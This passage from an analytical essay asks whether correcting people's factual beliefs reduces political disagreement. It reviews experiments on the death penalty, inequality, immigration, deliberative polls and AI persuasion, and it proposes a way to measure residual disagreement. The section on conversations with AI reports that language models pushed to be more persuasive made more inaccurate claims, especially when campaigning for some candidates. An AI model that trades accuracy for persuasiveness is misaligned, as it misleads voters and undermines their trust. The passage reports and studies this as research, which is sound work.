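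In *The Impact of Information on an Individual's Support of the Death Penalty*, Lambert and Clarke gave each of 730 students at a Michigan university an essay on deterrence research, the chance of sentencing an innocent person to death, or the general reasons for punishment. The essay about innocence slightly reduced support for the death penalty. According to a summary of *Executing the Innocent*, this kind of information lowered support at every point on the scale, even though many of the readers were probably retributivists.

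That should not be surprising, because a retributivist wants murderers to get what they deserve, and an innocent man does not deserve to die. Learning how often courts convict the wrong person may change her view of the death penalty, even though learning how many murders executions prevent would not. Marshall made an exception for retributivists as though no fact could matter to them, but perhaps only facts about deterrence don't matter to them.

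Watamura and colleagues tested the exception in Japan. They asked 8,000 people about the death penalty, and 44.5 percent supported it as retribution, 26.8 percent as a deterrent and 12 percent for other reasons. They waited two weeks before recruiting supporters from this group for four experiments, so that people would not feel bound by a reason they had just given. In each experiment, some participants read information about the death penalty and others did not.

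| What the participants read | Effect on support |
|---|---|
| An essay arguing that the death penalty does not deter crime | No detectable change |
| The story of a man wrongly imprisoned for nine years | Support fell |
| A statement that 4.1 percent of murder convictions are false | Support fell |
| In a separate experiment, a figure of 0.027, 1 or 4.1 percent | Support rose at the two higher figures |

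In the first three experiments, retributivists did not respond detectably differently from other supporters. The essay on deterrence had no detectable effect on either group, although about 69 percent of the pool of other supporters had chosen deterrence as their reason. Perhaps deterrence was not their real reason, as Watamura and colleagues suggest. Or perhaps these Japanese readers did not believe the essay, whose title referred to American research. The researchers did not check whether anyone's beliefs had changed, so the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

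The experiment could also have missed a real effect. Suppose deterrence was the crux for 30 percent of the participants, and the essay convinced half of them. Then 15 percent would have become less supportive. If each of them moved one step on the four-point scale, the average would have shifted by 0.15. The analysis included 236 people, about 118 in each condition. If their answers had a standard deviation of 0.7, an experiment of that size would miss a shift of 0.15 about six times in ten.

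The last two experiments are hard to reconcile, because the figure of 4.1 percent reduced support in one and increased it in the other. Watamura and colleagues suggest that supporters in the last experiment felt that someone was trying to change their minds and became more determined. That may be so, but it doesn't explain why the same figure had the opposite effect on similar people in the earlier experiment. At least one of the two results is probably due to chance.

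### Inequality, immigrants and foreign aid

Economists have run larger experiments on inequality. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015) recruited about 4,000 Americans online and showed half of them where their household income ranked and what they would have earned if growth since 1980 had benefited everyone equally. That half also learned that high tax rates on top incomes had not historically gone with slow growth, and that very few estates pay the estate tax, a tax on large inheritances.

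The information increased the share who called inequality a "very serious problem" by more than 35 percent. This effect was about 36 percent as large as the difference between liberals and conservatives. But the information hardly changed people's views on top tax rates, the minimum wage or food stamps. One might conclude that most people's opposition to redistribution depends on values that information about inequality can't change.

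Kuziemko and colleagues found two better explanations in follow-up experiments with about 6,000 more people. One was distrust of government. Over 89 percent of their participants agreed that politicians in Washington work to enrich themselves and their biggest donors, and learning about inequality made people trust the government even less. When the researchers deliberately lowered trust by asking about topics such as lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout, support fell for every anti-poverty programme except the minimum wage, which doesn't require the government to hand out money. So a person might learn that inequality is worse than she thought, want it reduced, and still vote against a tax because she expects politicians to waste the money. Her objection would be factual, but about a different fact from the one the researchers had corrected.

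The other explanation was that people did not connect the problem with the policies. An emotional presentation of life at the poverty line made participants more concerned about poverty but barely changed their policy views. When the researchers also showed what the minimum wage and food stamps provide to a family living at that line, support for the minimum wage and for most of the programmes rose. A facts-only delegate would not need the connection pointed out, because it recalculates the score of every policy whenever its credences change. Experiments on people may therefore understate how much the same facts would change their delegates' votes.

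The estate tax was an exception from the start. Learning how few estates pay it more than doubled support for increasing it, and the effect was almost unchanged a month later. Participants had been very wrong about the tax, and the correction addressed the obvious question of who pays it. Many seem to have opposed the tax because they thought it fell on ordinary families.

Americans also greatly overestimate how many immigrants live in the United States, but correcting them has had less effect. In seven survey experiments that Daniel Hopkins, John Sides and Jack Citrin reported in 2019, accurate figures brought people's estimates down but did little to change their attitudes to immigration. The researchers suggest that people may exaggerate the number of immigrants because they dislike immigration, rather than the other way round.

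The number of immigrants may also be the wrong fact to correct. Someone who wants less immigration because she thinks immigrants take jobs or commit crimes learns nothing about either from a population figure. Marino, Iacono and Mollerstrom (2024), in *(Mis-)Perceptions, information, and political polarization*, contrast this research with an experiment by Alexis Grigorieff and colleagues, who had more success with a set of facts that included immigrants' education and unemployment. This suggests that some people's attitudes depend on what they believe immigrants are like rather than how many they believe there are.

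In 2001, Martin Gilens tested facts that bore more directly on policy. He told some Americans that the crime rate had been falling, or that foreign aid took up less than one percent of the federal budget. Learning about the crime rate made people less keen on spending more on prisons, and learning about the aid budget made them less keen on cutting aid. The effects were stronger among people who already knew a lot about politics, perhaps because they were better at working out what a new fact implied.

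During the 2016 US presidential campaign, Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter, Jason Reifler and Thomas Wood tested fact-checks of misleading claims that Donald Trump had made in his convention speech and in a debate. The corrections made people's beliefs more accurate, even among his supporters, but did not measurably change how they felt about him. A voter who chose Trump for his views on judges would have no reason to abandon him over a crime statistic, even if she cared only about policy and updated her beliefs perfectly. The result is therefore not necessarily a sign of blind loyalty, as it is often taken to be, though for some supporters it may have been.

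### Whether shared facts close the gap

Most of these experiments measured whether people changed their views on average, but for a parliament of delegates, we need to know whether people who disagree come closer together. Marino and colleagues looked for this convergence in 59 studies of information and redistribution, which included 119 pieces or bundles of information.

People generally believed what they read. Only 32 of the 119 treatments included a direct test of the belief they were meant to correct, but misperceptions fell in 31 of those. Attitudes were harder to change. Of 185 measured effects on support for redistribution, 63 percent were not statistically significant. An earlier meta-analysis of 36 studies, by Emanuele Ciani and colleagues, similarly found that information about inequality had a sizeable effect on beliefs and concern but a rather small one on demand for redistribution.

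Marino and colleagues then compared how the information affected opposing groups, such as rich and poor or left and right. In 78 percent of 403 comparisons, it did not significantly change the gap between them. It widened the gap in 49 cases and narrowed it in 41. Yet when they surveyed 900 Americans about a real experiment, 52 percent expected the information to have reduced polarisation and 22 percent expected it to have increased it.

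These counts are only a rough guide. A comparison with few participants can miss a real effect, and at the usual 5 percent threshold about 20 of the 403 would be significant by chance even if information never affected the gap. Counting also gives a tiny change the same weight as a large one. The studies measured such different outcomes that Marino and colleagues thought it inappropriate to average them.

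Many of the cases in which the gap widened involved telling people their true position in the income distribution. Most people think they are closer to the middle than they are, so poor people learn that they are poorer than they thought and rich people that they are richer. If both care about their own income, the poor should want more redistribution and the rich less. Like the modernisers and traditionalists who both wanted a bridge, they have learned that their interests conflict, though their values haven't changed.

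Information about education spending tended to have the opposite effect. People who had underestimated how much the government already spent wanted smaller increases after learning the true amount, which brought them closer to people who had known it all along. Marino and colleagues found that gaps between people with different prior beliefs were more likely to narrow than to widen. That makes sense, because these groups differed on the fact the researchers corrected. Rich and poor people may differ on that fact too, but they also want different things.

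Telling people directly whether a policy works has a small but fairly reliable effect on their support for it. In 35 experimental comparisons involving 30,858 people, evidence of effectiveness raised support by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile of support to about the 54th. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), the political scientist Alexander Coppock argues that opponents and supporters usually move the same distance in the same direction, which leaves the gap between them unchanged.

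### A weekend of deliberation

Much larger changes have come from deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens meet to learn about and discuss an issue. In 2019 a project called America in One Room brought more than 500 registered voters together for a long weekend. They read balanced briefing materials on five issues, including immigration and health care, talked in small groups with moderators and questioned experts. James Fishkin, Alice Siu, Larry Diamond and Norman Bradburn reported in 2021 that Republicans and Democrats moved closer on many of the proposals that had most divided them. A control group answered the same survey questions without attending.

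The control group shows that the weekend changed people's views, but not which part of it did. Suppose a Republican arrives wanting to deport all undocumented immigrants. Over the weekend he learns what deportation would cost, hears a moral argument about families, and has dinner with a woman whose parents crossed the border illegally. If he leaves with a different view, it may be because he learned a fact, accepted an argument, or started to care about people he had not thought about before. He may also just have wanted to get along with his group. The facts-only rule permits a change of view only if it comes from learning a fact.

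Testing participants' knowledge before and after would not show whether the facts changed their views. Even if those who learned the most also changed their views the most, the moral arguments could be the cause, because people who listened carefully to the experts probably listened carefully to those arguments too.

Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer came closer to separating the stages in a 2003 study of an Australian citizens' jury. Twelve jurors considered the future of a controversial road through a rainforest. They first received briefings and visited the road, then discussed it as a group. Their attitudes changed more during the first stage than during the second. This suggests that learning influenced them more than arguing did, though twelve people is a very small sample. The first stage was also not purely factual, because a juror walking through a rainforest for the first time may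 come to love it as well as learn about soil erosion.

An experimenter could randomly assign people to read only the briefing, hear only the moral arguments, or attend the whole weekend event. If the briefing alone brought the parties nearly as close together as the whole weekend did, delegates updated only on facts could make most of the same change. If the briefing had little effect, deliberation would be better evidence for full reflection.

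### Conversations with AI

Written corrections are the same for everyone, but an AI can ask a person why she believes something and respond to her reasons. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this in 2024 with 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it in a conversation. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

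The experiment shows that people will give up beliefs they seem attached to if someone addresses their evidence. That weakens one argument against facts-only updating, which is that a principal would reject any correction her delegate accepted. But whether the Moon landings happened is a factual question, so the experiment provides little evidence about what moral conclusions people draw once their beliefs change.

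Later studies examined politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports three experiments in which nearly 77,000 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models that tried to change their attitudes. The researchers also checked the roughly 467,000 factual claims that the models made.

Models that made more factual claims were generally more persuasive. The researchers assigned instructions to the models at random and compared how many claims each instruction produced with how much it changed people's views, to check that the pattern was not just a difference between issues or participants. Telling a model to provide as much information as possible worked best, ahead of telling it to reframe the issue to suit the listener's moral values. The instructions may have differed in other ways, such as how confident they made the models sound, but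 the results suggest that many political attitudes depend at least partly on what people take to be facts.

The models' claims were not always true. Special training made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions up to 27 percent more. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also tended to make the models less accurate, apparently because a model that has to produce many facts starts to run out of accurate ones.

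Hause Lin and colleagues found much the same in 2025 when they had AI models campaign for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. The models changed voters' preferences more than television advertisements usually do, and relied mainly on facts and evidence. They became much less persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts. Some of their claims were inaccurate, and models made inaccurate claims more often when they supported candidates on the right.

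These experiments are good evidence that political judgments respond to apparent facts, but they don't show how much people would disagree if they all knew the real ones. A model that argues for one side selects claims that help that side. If a second model then argued for the other side, someone the first model had persuaded might return to her original view. And if a false claim persuades her, any agreement it produces is spurious and should disappear when she learns the truth.

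### What small and large effects can show

The experiments above suggest several reasons, besides a difference in values, why people may still disagree after a correction. The correction may have addressed the wrong fact, as a figure for the number of immigrants probably did for people worried about jobs. The participants may not have believed it, which is possible for the Japanese readers of the essay on deterrence. Or another belief may have cancelled its effect, as distrust of government seems to have done in the research on inequality.

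The question may also have been too crude to detect a change. When Delegate A learned that the drug-use site would save fewer lives than it had expected, its score for the site fell from +8 to +3, but it still voted yes. A yes-or-no survey question would have shown no effect, even though the delegate's position depended entirely on the facts.

A large effect is no easier to interpret. Some participants guess what the researchers want to hear and say it. Others may have already known the fact and only been reminded of it, so the effect may fade once they think about something else. The follow-up a month later makes this less likely for the estate tax. Information can also carry a moral message. The story of the man who spent nine years in prison shows readers that courts make mistakes, but it also makes them feel sorry for him. Watamura and colleagues found in all four experiments that people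 with more empathy for criminals supported the death penalty less. If the story worked by increasing empathy, it may have changed what readers cared about, as Brandt thought vivid facts could.

Even when an effect comes purely from correcting facts, it can be large without reducing disagreement, because both sides may move in the same direction or further apart. The size of the average change is therefore nearly irrelevant to a designer who wants to know how much delegates will still have to bargain about.

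### Measuring residual disagreement

A better experiment would begin by finding out which facts matter to each participant. A few weeks before showing anyone evidence, the experimenter would ask people on both sides to rate their position from 0 to 100 and say which findings would change it. Asking for reasons isn't enough, because people endorse every reason on their side. The experimenter should also ask how large a finding would have to be to change their position. Someone might say they would oppose the death penalty if more than one in a hundred of those executed were innocent, which is far more useful than learning that they worry about mistakes.

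The experimenter would then present evidence on those cruxes, from sources the participants had said in advance they would trust, and ask what they now believed. A control group would answer the same questions after reading about something else. The control group matters because the experimenter has sorted people by their first answers. Some of those who gave an extreme answer were just in an unusual mood, and their next answer will be more moderate whatever they read.

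The most important measure is the gap between the two sides. Suppose equal numbers of supporters and opponents start with average scores of 80 and 20.

| Result | Supporters | Opponents | Average of everyone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 80 | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Both sides move down by 10 | 70 | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| Each side moves 15 towards the other | 65 | 35 | 50 | 30 |
| Only the supporters move | 60 | 20 | 40 | 40 |

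A study that reported only the average would show an effect in the second row, where the evidence resolved none of the disagreement, and no effect in the third, where it resolved half.

Participants will seldom accept the evidence completely, so the experimenter must also estimate what would happen if they did. Say supporters initially think that each execution prevents five murders, and opponents think it prevents one. The evidence brings the supporters down to three, so the gap in belief shrinks from 4 to 2. Meanwhile the gap in judgment shrinks from 60 to 48. If B is the gap in belief and G the gap in judgment, the residual disagreement is roughly

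G_residual = G_after − B_after × (G_before − G_after) / (B_before − B_after)

In this case the estimate is 48 − 2 × (12 / 2) = 36, or 60 percent of the original disagreement. If the gap in judgment had also shrunk in the control group, from 60 to 57, without any change in beliefs, the experimenter should use 57 in place of 60, which raises the estimate to 48 − 2 × (9 / 2) = 39.

Under the formula, each further step towards shared beliefs has the same effect as the last, which may be wrong. A supporter whose threshold is two murders prevented per execution won't change her mind if she learns the number is three, but will if it is one. The experimenter could check this against the thresholds people gave at the start. If people usually do what they said they would, designers could rely more on hypothetical questions, which are far cheaper than experiments. If they don't, a delegate built from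 such answers would sometimes vote differently from its principal, once informed.

She also needs to check that the evidence changed participants' factual beliefs and not their values. She could ask them, before and after they see the evidence, how many murders an execution would have to prevent to justify a given risk of killing an innocent person. If their answers stay the same while the gap closes, the change in factual beliefs probably closed it. If their answers change, some of the agreement came from a change in values, and delegates updated only on facts would not have reached that much agreement.

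Finally, the result applies only to the facts that the experimenter corrected. The remaining 39 points might come from values, or from beliefs about costs, racial bias or the reliability of juries. She could correct those beliefs next, first one at a time to see which matter, and then all together, because someone with several reasons may change their mind only after losing the last one. Like Brandt among the Hopi, though, she could never rule out a factual difference she had not thought of. Her estimate would therefore be an upper limit on the disagreement due to values, at least if correcting any remaining factual differences would not drive the two sides further apart.
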